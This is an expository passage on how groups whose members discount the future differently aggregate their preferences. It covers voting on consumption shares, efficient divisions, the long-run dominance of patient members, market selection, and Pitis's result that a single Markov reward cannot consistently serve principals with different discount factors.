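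Borissov and colleagues call the election procedure "quite contrived and complex". Competing candidates seem less contrived than a ballot that excludes popular plans, but the assumption about commitment does not fit real governments very well. They cannot dictate every later budget, but they can make some commitments that outlast an election, such as signing long contracts or building dams.

### Voting on one period at a time

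Gerald Kramer in 1972 and Kenneth Shepsle in 1979 independently proposed a method for choices with several parts that does not need candidates. The group votes on one part at a time, taking the others as given. The result is an equilibrium if every part would win a majority given all the rest. For plans, the group votes on each period's consumption with correct expectations about later votes.

The method doesn't single out one plan when applied directly to the household's oil. Every plan that uses up the oil is an equilibrium, because fixing the amounts for two days also fixes the third. If the members expect to burn 50 litres tomorrow and 25 the day after, exactly 100 remain for today, and everyone votes to burn them. If they expect to burn one litre on each of the two later days, everyone votes to burn 173 today.

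Borissov and colleagues solve this by having the group vote on the share of the remaining stock to consume. If the household expects tomorrow to burn two-thirds of whatever is left, each litre burned today reduces consumption on both later days, so the members face a real choice. Constantine's preferred shares win, and the household burns 57% of the stock on the first day, 67% of the remainder on the second and everything left on the third. These shares again come to 100, 50 and 25 litres. The equivalent for a fishing village is to set future catches as a percentage of the fish stock instead of in tonnes.

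The result holds well beyond this example, including for renewable resources and an unlimited future. If all members have the same felicity and foresee later votes correctly, the outcome is the median member's best plan. In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) get the same result for a succession of committees that each control consumption only briefly and anticipate how later committees will vote.

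A group that votes this way is consistent but dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense, like the five villagers who always followed their median member. All the other members may prefer another plan, but they never get to choose between the two whole plans because the group votes one period at a time.

Borissov and colleagues acknowledge that perfect foresight is a restrictive assumption. Members' preferred shares generally depend on what they expect, although they do not with logarithmic felicity and a fixed stock. If expectations are wrong, each vote still has a winner, but the winning shares need not form the median member's best plan. If members differ in felicity, the member with the median discount factor may not want the median share. In an economy with diminishing returns to capital, however, the median discount factor alone still determines the steady state that voting can sustain.

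## Dividing consumption efficiently between patient and impatient people

The household with the heating oil had to agree on one schedule because its members shared the warmth. If each had a separate supply, the lodger could burn more on the first day and Patience more on the third. Economists call a division efficient if nobody can gain from changing it without somebody else losing. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, worked out how an efficient group divides its consumption when members discount at different rates, and what discount rate the group as a whole then has.

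### A new cake at every moment

Gollier and Zeckhauser imagine that a new cake arrives at every moment and that the group has to eat it at once. Nobody can save cake for later, so the group takes the total $z(t)$ as fixed and decides only how to divide it. In the main case, member $i$ discounts exponentially at a rate $\delta_i$ and gets felicity $u_i(c_i)$ from their own slice alone. Every efficient division maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

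$$\sum_i \lambda_i \int_0^\infty e^{-\delta_i t}\, u_i(c_i(t))\, dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i(t) = z(t),$$

for some weights $\lambda_i$ chosen at the start. Since no cake can move between dates, the group can solve this one cake at a time. An extra crumb must add the same amount to the sum whoever eats it, because otherwise the group could gain by passing a crumb from one member to another:

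$$\lambda_i\, e^{-\delta_i t}\, u_i'(c_i(t)) = m(t) \quad \text{for every member } i.$$

Here $u_i'$ is marginal felicity, the extra felicity from a little more consumption, and $m(t)$ is the value, judged at the start, of slightly enlarging the cake at time $t$. The group's discount rate is how fast $m(t)$ falls when the size of the cake stays the same. If the cakes were growing, a little extra cake would lose value over time even for people with no impatience.

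The factor $e^{-\delta_i t}$ shrinks faster for an impatient member than for a patient one. To keep the two sides of the condition equal, the impatient member's marginal felicity must rise relative to the patient member's, which happens only if the impatient member consumes relatively less over time.

### Tolerance for fluctuations

How fast the slices change depends on how much people mind uneven consumption. Gollier and Zeckhauser measure this by a member's tolerance for consumption fluctuations,

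$$T_i(c) = -\frac{u_i'(c)}{u_i''(c)}.$$

If a person's tolerance is 50 units, one more unit of consumption lowers their marginal felicity by about 2%. A person with zero tolerance insists on perfectly steady consumption. Economists also use this quantity, the inverse of absolute risk aversion, to describe attitudes to risk, but this model contains no risk.

Taking logarithms of the condition above and differentiating with respect to time, with the total held constant, gives

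$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = T_i\,\big(\delta(t) - \delta_i\big),$$

where $\delta(t)$ is the group's discount rate. Members who are more patient than the group get growing slices, and the rest get shrinking ones. The total does not change, so these gains and losses must cancel out, which determines the group's rate:

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_i T_i\, \delta_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

The group's discount rate is therefore the mean of its members' rates, weighted by their tolerances. Tolerance matters because, as Gollier and Zeckhauser show, when the group moves consumption from one date to another, each member absorbs a share of the change proportional to their tolerance. If a patient member has zero tolerance and an impatient one has some, the patient member's consumption never changes. Any postponement falls entirely on the impatient member, so the group discounts at the impatient member's rate.

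### Two families and an orchard

Suppose two families share an orchard that produces 200 crates of fruit a year, none of which will keep. One family discounts at 5% a year and the other at 1%, and they start with 100 crates each. Both have logarithmic felicity, so their marginal felicity is $1/c$ and their tolerance equals their consumption. The group's rate is then the average of 5% and 1%, weighted by how much each family eats. The impatient family's share of the harvest is

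$$\frac{e^{-0.05t}}{e^{-0.05t} + e^{-0.01t}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.04t}}.$$

| Year | Impatient family's crates | Patient family's crates | Group's discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 3.00% |
| 10 | 80 | 120 | 2.61% |
| 25 | 54 | 146 | 2.08% |
| 50 | 24 | 176 | 1.48% |
| 100 | 4 | 196 | 1.07% |

With logarithmic felicity, the group's discount function is the same as under the fixed-weight sum for common consumption. The difference is that here the patient family receives more fruit as its influence grows.

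The families could reach this division by borrowing and lending. Pakhnin notes that, with complete financial markets, any efficient division of private consumption can arise this way. While the harvest stays constant, the market interest rate equals the group's discount rate. If the harvest grew by 2% a year, the interest rate would be 2 percentage points higher at every date.

For the two families to start with equal consumption, the patient family must own five-sixths of the orchard. At these interest rates, all the fruit it will ever consume is worth 10,000 of today's crates, while the impatient family's is worth 2,000. If each family owned half the orchard, the impatient one would borrow and start by consuming 167 crates. The group's discount rate would then be 4.3% at first, 2.6% after 50 years and 1.3% after a century. With logarithmic felicity, equal ownership has the same effect as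 normalizing the families' utilities so that a permanent benefit is worth the same to both.

### Why the rate falls

The orchard's discount rate falls because the patient family's tolerance grows along with its consumption. If tolerance rises with consumption at the same constant slope $T'$ for every member, the rate changes at the speed

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -T' \times \text{variance of the } \delta_i,$$

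where the variance uses the members' tolerances as weights. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, an earlier version of their paper, derived this formula. For the orchard, $T'$ is 1 and the variance starts at 0.0004, so the rate falls by 0.04 percentage points a year. By year 50, one family eats most of the fruit, the variance is smaller, and the rate falls by only 0.017 points a year.

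Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the group's discount rate declines over time whenever members have different constant rates and everyone's tolerance rises with consumption, even if the slopes differ or are not constant. Patient members consume more as time passes, so they become more tolerant and their discount rates get more weight in the average. If everyone's tolerance fell with consumption, the group's rate would rise instead.

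If tolerance is constant, the weights do not change and neither does the group's rate. Suppose both families always have a tolerance of 100 crates. The group then discounts at 3%, and each year the impatient family's consumption falls by 2 crates while the patient family's rises by 2. After 50 years, the impatient family would have nothing left. From then on, only the patient family's consumption could change, and the group's rate would drop to 1%. Gollier and Zeckhauser avoid this complication by assuming that marginal felicity grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which rules out constant tolerance.

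Economists usually assume that tolerance rises with consumption, and it is hard to imagine someone for whom it doesn't. If a person's tolerance were constant, losing ten crates would raise their marginal felicity by the same percentage whether they started with twenty crates or ten thousand.

### Gollier and Zeckhauser's calibrations

Gollier and Zeckhauser's numerical examples use power felicity, for which $T = c/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is relative risk aversion. People with a higher $\gamma$ care more about steady consumption. Logarithmic felicity is the case $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 2$ and equal weights, the orchard's rate would take twice as long to fall, reaching 1.48% after 100 years instead of 50.

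In one example, two members discount at 20% and 5%, and $\gamma$ is only 0.1, meaning they hardly mind fluctuations in consumption. The impatient member therefore takes almost everything for about nine years, and the patient member takes almost everything afterwards. The group's discount rate falls from 19.5% in year 7 to 6% in year 11. Gollier and Zeckhauser also describe an extreme version in which both members need a minimum to survive and do not mind fluctuations above it. The whole surplus then passes at once from the impatient member to the patient one, and the group's rate drops from the higher value to the lower. They compare this to quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

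Another example has a large population whose discount rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%, so that low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare. With $\gamma = 2$ and weights proportional to the members' rates, the group's rate after $t$ years is

$$\delta(t) = \frac{3}{t + 40}.$$

The group's discount rate is 7.5% at first, 5% after 20 years and 2.1% after a century. It tends to zero because the population includes people with rates arbitrarily close to zero. Members with rates above 7.5% consume less over time from the start, while everyone else's consumption rises and then falls. For example, a person who discounts at 3% consumes most in year 60, when the group's rate reaches 3%.

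In the 2003 version, Gollier and Zeckhauser remarked that a short-term rate of 7.5% would match government practice, but that a rate of zero for the distant future would surprise people. The 7.5% depends heavily on the weights, which are proportional to members' discount rates and so give impatient people larger shares of consumption at the start. With equal weights, the same population's rate would still decline, but from 5% at first to 1.4% after a century.

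A group's patience can depend on its wealth. In a final example, two members have equal weights. One discounts at 5% and has logarithmic felicity. The other discounts at 20% and has a relative risk aversion of 10, so the second member's tolerance rises only a tenth as fast with consumption. If the group has 0.5 units to share, the impatient member gets nearly all of it, and the group's discount rate starts at almost 20%. With 1 unit, the rate starts at about 10%. Most of any consumption beyond that goes to the patient member, who is also more tolerant, so with 2 units the rate starts at 6.4%.

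Rich societies could therefore be more patient than poor ones even if no individual's discount rate changed with wealth. But this requires the patient people's tolerance to rise faster. If the impatient people's tolerance rose faster, growth would make the group less patient, and if everyone's rose at the same constant rate, wealth would have no effect.

### A falling rate and a consistent plan

Gollier and Zeckhauser do not prove that the group is inconsistent, although the orchard's falling discount rate looks like the one that made Constantine and Patience break their plans. In the 2003 version, they state that a declining group rate does not imply inconsistency.

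The rates in the table apply to calendar dates, not to distances from the present. Suppose a small repair would use 10 crates in year 50 and yield 10.2 crates in year 51, a return of 2%. The families approve it in year 0 because the group's rate for those years is about 1.5%. If they keep to their division, the patient family will eat 176 of the 200 crates in year 50, so the group's rate will still be about 1.5% and the families will approve the repair again.

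In year 50, what remains of the original division is also still efficient, but it corresponds to weights of 12% and 88% instead of equal ones. The rule that kept Constantine and Patience consistent would produce the same weights. *Two time-consistent Paretian solutions to the intertemporal resource allocation problem* (Sprumont, 2025) gives a general condition for this kind of consistency. If society ranks future plans separately after every possible history of consumption, its rankings are time consistent if and only if they all come from a single ranking of whole lifetime streams.

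If a planner instead returned to equal weights in year 50, as with the twins, the group's rate would go back up to 3% and the planner would reject the repair.

Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, say that the efficient plan is time inconsistent if the planner cannot commit to it. The apparent conflict with Gollier and Zeckhauser arises because Heal and Millner have in mind a planner who may revise the division at every date. They also show that the original plan stays in place if any change needs everyone's consent. If a change in year 50 could help one family without hurting the other, the families could have included it in their plan from the start, and the original plan would not have been efficient.

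Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that members can commit to their consumption plans at the start, because their model also allows members' own discount rates to vary over time, which might make them want to change their plans. The two families have constant rates, so they need only an enforceable contract. If each family owns half the orchard, the impatient one eats more than its half of the harvest until year 40 and less afterwards. In year 60 it would prefer to stop repaying the patient family, but in year 0 it would also have preferred never to repay. Its preferences have not changed, so the contract is needed only to protect the patient family from default.

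### When the group also manages the resource

Because the fruit will not keep, the families cannot choose how much to eat in total at any given time. Heal and Millner extend the model to groups that manage a common resource, such as a stock of capital or fish. In a fishing village, for instance, the planner decides how many fish to catch and how to divide them among households, and any fish left in the water can breed.

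For power and logarithmic felicity, this makes no difference to the group's discount rate. If $w_i$ is member $i$'s initial weight, the group's rate is the average of the members' rates with weights

$$\left(w_i\, e^{-\delta_i t}\right)^{1/\gamma},$$

however the resource grows. If the two families could plant more trees, the harvests would change, but the last column of their table would not.

With other felicity functions, the answer depends on what the group's discount rate is for. Gollier and Zeckhauser's rate describes how the group values changes to a given stream of total consumption. Heal and Millner also ask what discount rate would lead an imaginary single owner, with the members' common felicity function, to choose the same total consumption as the group.

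In their example, half the weight belongs to people who discount at 4% and half to people who discount at 2%. The resource is a stock of capital, and tolerance rises with the square of consumption. At first, the imaginary owner needs a discount rate above 4%, higher than anyone's in the group, because an owner who consumes the whole total has more tolerance than all the members combined. Two people who consume 1 unit each have a combined tolerance of 2, while one person who consumes 2 units has a tolerance of 4. This extra tolerance would make the owner readier than the group to save now and consume later, so the owner must be more impatient to end up with the same plan.

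This does not mean that the group has two conflicting policies. Heal and Millner show that every such imaginary owner applies the same interest rate to small projects as the group does, and that these owners' discount rates all approach the lowest rate in the group in the long run. But a discount rate estimated from a country's total saving could easily be higher than that of every person in it.

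Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, applied the formula for power felicity to a dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, who recommended rates of pure time preference of 0.1% and 1.5% a year. With equal weights, the combined rate starts at 0.8%, and after a century it has fallen to 0.38% if $\gamma$ is 1 and 0.56% if $\gamma$ is 2. Heal and Millner used the combined rates in a model of the climate and the economy to estimate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. For every value of $\gamma$ they tried between 1 and 3, the estimate lay between those from Stern's and Nordhaus's rates.

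They present this as a fair compromise between ethical positions, but the formula treats economists' opinions as personal tastes. Gamma discounting has the same problem. The efficient division lets people who hold Stern's view consume more later, which does not address their concern about what everyone else will have.

### Whether greater differences make the rate fall faster

The variance of members' discount rates drives the decline in the group's rate. In *Heterogeneous Impatience of Individual Consumers and Decreasing Impatience of the Representative Consumer*, Hara (2019) shows that a more varied group is bound to have a faster decline only under a strict definition of "more varied". Hara assumes that everyone has the same power or logarithmic felicity, and measures the decline in proportion to the current rate, so that a fall from 4% to 3% counts as much as one from 2% to 1.5%.

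By this measure, the speed of the decline at any date is

$$-\frac{\delta'(t)}{\delta(t)} = \frac{1}{\gamma} \times \frac{\text{variance of the } \delta_i}{\text{mean of the } \delta_i},$$

where the mean and variance use the members' shares of consumption at that date. One group's rate therefore falls faster than another's at every date only if its ratio of variance to mean is higher at every date. A wider spread of discount rates at the start, with the same mean, does not guarantee this.

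Suppose a second orchard belongs to families that discount at 2% and 4% and also start with equal consumption. Both orchards have a rate of 3% at first, but the rate of the original one, with families at 1% and 5%, falls four times as fast. After 150 years the original orchard's rate is falling more slowly, by 0.04% of its value a year compared with 0.09% for the second. The wider gap between the original orchard's families moved the fruit to the patient one sooner, so by then that family was eating nearly all of it, leaving little variation in who ate it.

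Hara gives a similar example with logarithmic felicity and discount rates of 1% and 7%. Moving the two rates slightly further apart speeds up the proportional decline for about the first 85 years and slows it after that. Hara points out that 85 years is well within the period that matters for climate policy.

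## Why the most patient member comes to dominate

In both orchards, the patient family ends up with nearly all the fruit, although one pair of discount rates is four percentage points apart and the other only two. Every efficient plan that gives weight to both members has this outcome, provided that the total they share stays within fixed limits. Pakhnin shows why by rewriting the group's weighted sum so that the patient member's discounting applies to everybody. If member 1 is more patient than member 2, the sum becomes

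$$W = \sum_t \beta_1^t \left[\, w_1\, u(c_{1,t}) + \left(\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}\right)^{t} w_2\, u(c_{2,t}) \right].$$

Inside the brackets, member 1's weight never changes, while member 2's shrinks by the ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ every period. Suppose that their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, that they start with equal weights, and that both have logarithmic felicity, so that consumption is proportional to weight:

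| Periods | Impatient member's weight relative to the patient one's | Impatient member's share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The impatient member's weight relative to the patient member's halves every 68 periods. Different starting weights would change when the patient member takes over, but not the eventual result. If the impatient member started with 99 times as much weight, their weights would be equal after 453 periods and then diverge as in the table. A tiny difference in patience therefore decides who eventually dominates, but if each period is a year, most of the shift happens after both members have died. Alcalá adds that anyone who starts with some weight still has some at every finite date, so dominance becomes complete only in the limit.

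### Ramsey's conjecture

John Rae argued in 1834 that people with little desire to accumulate become poor and those with a strong desire become rich. Irving Fisher later traced the distribution of wealth to differences in time preference. But the idea is usually called Ramsey's conjecture, after Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 extended his model of national saving to people with different discount rates. He expected that in equilibrium the most patient people would own all the capital and everyone else would consume only enough to stay alive.

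Ramsey did not work out this version of the model or define its equilibrium. Pakhnin describes two ways economists later completed it. In 1980, Robert Becker assumed that nobody can borrow. In 1982, Truman Bewley assumed complete financial markets, in which people can buy and sell promises to deliver goods at any future date.

In a settled economy, the interest rate must equal the discount rate of the most patient people. They would keep adding to their savings if it were higher and draw down their savings if it were lower. If their discount factor is 0.99, the interest rate is 1.01% per period. Someone with a factor of 0.98 would need a rate of 2.04% to choose steady consumption. At 1.01%, that person prefers to consume more now and then reduce consumption by about 1% each period.

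Suppose a worker with a discount factor of 0.98 and logarithmic felicity has no savings and earns 100 in every period forever. In Bewley's economy, the worker can borrow against all future wages, which are worth 10,000 at the economy's interest rate. The worker's best plan is to spend 2% of their remaining wealth each period, so they start by consuming 200. After 68 periods their consumption falls below their wage, and after 500 it is about 1.2, because nearly the whole wage goes to interest. Consumption approaches zero but never reaches it, because logarithmic felicity makes each extra unit of consumption more valuable without limit as consumption falls. If that value were bounded, the worker would consume nothing after a finite time.

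In Becker's economy, the same worker consumes 100 in every period. They would have spent any savings they started with and then lived on their wages. Becker proved that there is only one stationary equilibrium, in which the most patient people own all the capital. So Ramsey was right about capital in both versions, but the less patient end up with almost nothing only in Bewley's.

The outcome depends on whether people can borrow against their wages, rather than on whether they can borrow at all. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* describes a middle case in which households may borrow, but no household's debts can exceed the capital it owns. An impatient household can then borrow against a machine it owns, but not against its future earnings.

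International comparisons give the conjecture some indirect support. Pakhnin cites Dohmen and colleagues, who found that average patience accounts for about 40% of the variation in income per head among 76 countries. This fits Rae's view that patient people become richer, but it does not show that they eventually own everything, and wealth may also make people more patient.

### Accurate beliefs can make up for impatience

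A similar question arises in finance, where economists have long argued that markets drive out traders who make mistakes. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that better forecasters would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to true values. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys attempts to prove this. In its main model, traders live forever, share a total supply of goods that stays within fixed limits, and can bet on every possible event. They may differ in their discount factors and in the probabilities they assign to events.

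An efficient division must now satisfy

$$w_i\, \beta_i^t\, p_i(h_t)\, u_i'(c_i) = m(h_t) \quad \text{for every trader } i,$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far and $p_i(h_t)$ is the probability that trader $i$ gave to it in advance. Each period therefore multiplies a trader's weight by their discount factor and by the probability they had assigned to what then happened. An impatient trader loses weight steadily, and a bad forecaster loses it by betting on the wrong events.

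Suppose three traders bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Anna has a discount factor of 0.98 and knows the coin is fair. Ben and Clara both have a factor of 0.99, but Ben thinks the chance of heads is 55% and Clara thinks it is 60%. After one head and one tail, Anna's weight has been multiplied by $0.98^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2401$, Ben's by $0.99^2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2426$ and Clara's by $0.99^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.2352$. Ben's weight rises relative to both others, and Anna's rises relative to Clara's.

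Blume and Easley express this comparison as a survival index,

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_k \rho_k \log \frac{\rho_k}{\rho_{i,k}},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\rho_{i,k}$ is the probability that trader $i$ gives it. The sum, known as relative entropy, measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is zero if they are exactly right.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | $\log \beta$ | Belief error | Survival index |
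|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| Ben | 0.99 | 55% | −0.0101 | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |
| Clara | 0.99 | 60% | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |

Any trader whose index is below the highest almost surely vanishes, meaning their consumption tends to zero. Ben therefore drives out both Anna, who is right about the coin, and Clara, who is as patient as he is. If the total to be shared is constant, market prices come to reflect Ben's belief that heads has a 55% chance, so they stay wrong forever. Without Ben, Anna would drive out Clara, although Clara is more patient. At these discount factors, a trader as patient as Ben and Clara outlasts Anna only if their estimate of the chance of heads is within about seven percentage points of the true chance.

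Selection is slow, as it was without uncertainty. Ben's average advantage over Anna doubles his weight relative to hers only every 135 tosses. For the first 380 tosses or so, luck typically matters more than this advantage.

If all traders have the same discount factor, who survives depends on the accuracy of their beliefs. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if some traders have correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs survive, and Blume and Easley extended this to every efficient division of a bounded total. With logarithmic felicity, each trader's share of wealth then changes after each coin toss by Bayes' rule, as if it were the probability that the trader's forecast is true. Unequal discount factors bias this process toward the more patient traders' forecasts, however the coin lands.

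Traders can also tie. If two equally patient traders put a fair coin's chance of heads at 45% and 55%, neither is driven out of the market. Luck moves wealth back and forth between them, so each repeatedly comes close to owning everything, and prices never settle.

### When the most patient do not win

Attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption do not affect who survives in a bounded economy. Once a trader's weight becomes negligible, only an enormous marginal felicity can satisfy the efficiency condition, so the trader's consumption must be close to zero whatever the shape of their felicity function. In a growing economy, the shape does matter. If total consumption grows at a rate $g$ and members have power felicity with different values of $\gamma$, Blume and Easley's index becomes

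$$\hat{s}_i = s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,g.$$

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also combines patience, accuracy of beliefs and relative risk aversion into one index, but defines it so that the investor with the lowest value survives.

Take two people with correct beliefs in an economy that grows by 2% a year. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and a $\gamma$ of 2, so the index is −0.030. The other has a discount factor of 0.98 and a $\gamma$ of 1, so the index is −0.020, and this less patient person comes to dominate. The more patient one strongly prefers steady consumption and so borrows now against higher future income. Blume and Easley point out that this would happen even without uncertainty, so it is misleading to attribute it to risk aversion.

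The more patient person's share tends to zero, but because the economy is growing, their consumption still rises by about 1.5% a year. If both people had logarithmic felicity, the share of the person with a discount factor of 0.98 would tend to zero, but their consumption would still rise by about 1% a year.

Patience may not be enough when markets are incomplete, because people then cannot make every bet they want to. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders keep buying an asset that always doubles their money. One knows this, while the other always expects the money to triple. They are equally patient, and both save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period, and the optimist saves three-eighths. Since both earn the same return, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to 2.5% in nine periods.

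The accurate trader cannot profit from the optimist's mistake, because the asset either doubles or triples their money and no available security pays out in only one of those cases. The mistake has the same effect as extra patience. The accurate trader would lose even with a discount factor of 0.40 against the optimist's 0.35. Blume and Easley also cite an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the market drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs when the only assets are money and one risky investment.

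Another exception comes from recursive utility, which lets a person's dislike of risk differ from their dislike of changes in consumption over time. In a discounted sum of power felicities, the single number $\gamma$ determines both. Borovička's *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (2020) studies markets in which people have recursive preferences. QuantEcon's lecture on it, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, explains that traders with distorted beliefs can then survive and even dominate. These results are about errors of belief rather than differences in patience, but they undermine the idea that one simple index determines the outcome in every case.

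Patient members also don't come to dominate if the planner keeps resetting everyone's weights to be equal. Pakhnin reports a result by Drugeon and Wigniolle for a planner who does this and foresees doing so. Two members with the same felicity function then consume equal amounts at every date, and their patience affects only the group's total consumption.

### When members share one stream

Under common consumption, the patient member gains control of the plan but cannot gain a larger share of the consumption. Suppose Constantine and Patience share a stock of heating oil that must last indefinitely, and both have logarithmic felicity. Alone, Constantine would burn half of the remaining oil each day and Patience would burn a fifth. If they start with equal weights and keep to their joint plan, they burn 29% of the remaining oil on the first day, 24% on the third, 21% on the sixth and 20% on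 the eleventh, by which time they are following Patience's preferences almost exactly.

Constantine is as warm as Patience throughout. From the third day onwards, he is warmer than he would have been under the plan he preferred, which would have burned three-quarters of the oil in the first two days. Similarly, if a village kept to an efficient plan for its fishing ground, everyone would still eat as the catch gradually approached the level the most patient villager wants.

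### Patient and impatient funders

People can also pay for a shared good separately, without agreeing on a plan. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, considers private funders who care about the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest settings, the patient funders spend nothing at first and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

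For example, suppose an impatient funder who discounts at 5% a year has £90 million and a patient one who discounts at 1% has £10 million. The good's value each year is the logarithm of total spending on it, and both funders commit to a schedule at the start. In today's money, after allowing for investment returns, the impatient funder begins by spending £4.6 million a year and reduces this by 5% annually. Its money runs out after about 77 years, when its annual spending has fallen to £100,000. The patient funder then starts spending at that level and reduces its spending by only 1% a year.

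The patient funder waits because the early years already have plenty of money. At the start, the patient funder values a pound invested until the handover 21 times as much as a pound spent immediately. If the funders had £50 million each, the handover would come after 36 years.

The patient funder eventually controls all the spending, but the impatient one benefits too. An impatient funder with £50 million would start by spending £2.5 million a year if nobody else were contributing. If an equally rich patient funder will pay for the later years, the impatient funder can start at £3 million a year. Trammell describes a "first-mover advantage" for less patient funders, who can spend early and leave others to provide for the future.

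This outcome is inefficient. While the impatient funder is paying, spending follows a constant discount rate of 5%, so the funders could make the same three-date bargain that rules out compromise discount factors. If the impatient funder moved a little spending from the middle of that period to its beginning and end, the patient funder would gain and could make a small payment in return that left both better off.

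Trammell applies the model to laws that require charitable funds to spend a minimum amount each year. Such a law would force the patient funder to add money when the good needs it least. The loss can be very large for a small fund. As a patient funder's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero, their payoff from acting on their own discount rate typically grows without limit relative to their payoff from acting on a higher rate.

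### Whether the outcome discredits efficiency

Pakhnin concludes that efficiency is a problematic standard when people differ in patience. In a bounded economy, every efficient plan that gives weight to two people eventually leaves the less patient one with almost nothing, even if they start with equal shares and their discount factors differ only slightly. Pakhnin informally describes this as "starve to death". Changing the starting weights prevents this outcome only if the planner gives the more patient person no weight.

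A defender of efficiency can answer that the less patient person chose this. The worker in Bewley's economy starts by doubling their consumption, and at that point judges the whole plan to be as good as a 22% rise in wages in every period. A ban on borrowing would take this gain away and would also hurt the lenders, who want to make the loan.

Some evidence suggests that people do strike bargains of this kind. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv ran laboratory experiments in which pairs with different discount factors played a coordination game repeatedly, with no fixed end. When the factors were far apart, the impatient players commonly received the higher payoffs at first and the patient players received them from then on. Even small differences made coordination failures significantly less frequent, because players could settle on letting the more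 impatient one go first. But giving up the better payoff in a game is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up nearly all of one's future wages.

The defence works better for a person than for a family. With annual periods, the worker's consumption does not fall below their wage for 68 years, so their descendants repay most of the loan. The descendants did not choose the loan, and the worker who did gave consumption 100 years later only 13% of the weight of current consumption. A plan that is efficient for the founders of two families can therefore be terrible for their great-grandchildren. Becker's ban on borrowing is inefficient by the founders' standards, but it stops parents from spending their children's wages.

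The forecast of starvation also assumes that the total is bounded. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the less patient family in the logarithmic example gets richer every generation, even though its share of the total still tends to zero. The objection to efficiency is then about extreme inequality, which many people will find less troubling than destitution.

When consumption is private, a planner can let people trade instead of choosing how to divide it. Pakhnin warns that this does not work for common resources. A village can issue tradable fishing quotas, and governments can issue tradable carbon permits. Trade then determines who uses them, but the number to issue must be decided some other way.

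## Why one Markov reward cannot serve principals with different discount factors

A village could let an artificial agent decide its total catch on behalf of all the villagers, who would be the agent's principals. Designers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designers must therefore express what the principals want as a reward. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single Markov reward, the usual kind, cannot do this consistently if the principals have different discount factors and every principal's preferences count.

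### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning usually treats a problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $R(s,a)$. It then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before. For the village, the state might be the number of fish in the water, the action the day's catch, and the reward the felicity from eating it.

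A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a memoryless policy, the action depends only on the current state. Other policies may depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of following a policy $\Pi$ from a state is the expected sum of the discounted rewards. If the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\Pi$, the value has two parts:

$$V(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \beta\, V(T(s,a), \Pi)$$

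This is the Bellman equation, where $T(s,a)$ is the probability distribution over the next state and $\beta$ is the discount factor. If there are finitely many states and actions, an agent with one Markov reward and one discount factor below 1 always has a memoryless optimal policy, because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

### The agent that always plays

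In Pitis's example, an agent chooses every day between work and play. A day of play brings a reward of 0.5 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work brings 0.3 under an objective with a factor of 0.9. The objectives might belong to two principals or be the competing interests of one person. There is only one state, because every day offers the same choice. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

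| Plan | Discounted play | Discounted work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

A day of play is worth more than a day of work if it comes today (0.5 against 0.3), but less if it comes tomorrow (0.25 against 0.27) or at any later date. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If it replans each day with the same weights, it keeps putting off work and ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

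Foresight alone does not help. Suppose the agent correctly predicts its later choices, and those choices depend only on the state. Playing today leaves the state unchanged, so whether the agent plays or works today, it will make the same choices from tomorrow on. Playing adds 0.5 now and working adds only 0.3, so it plays.

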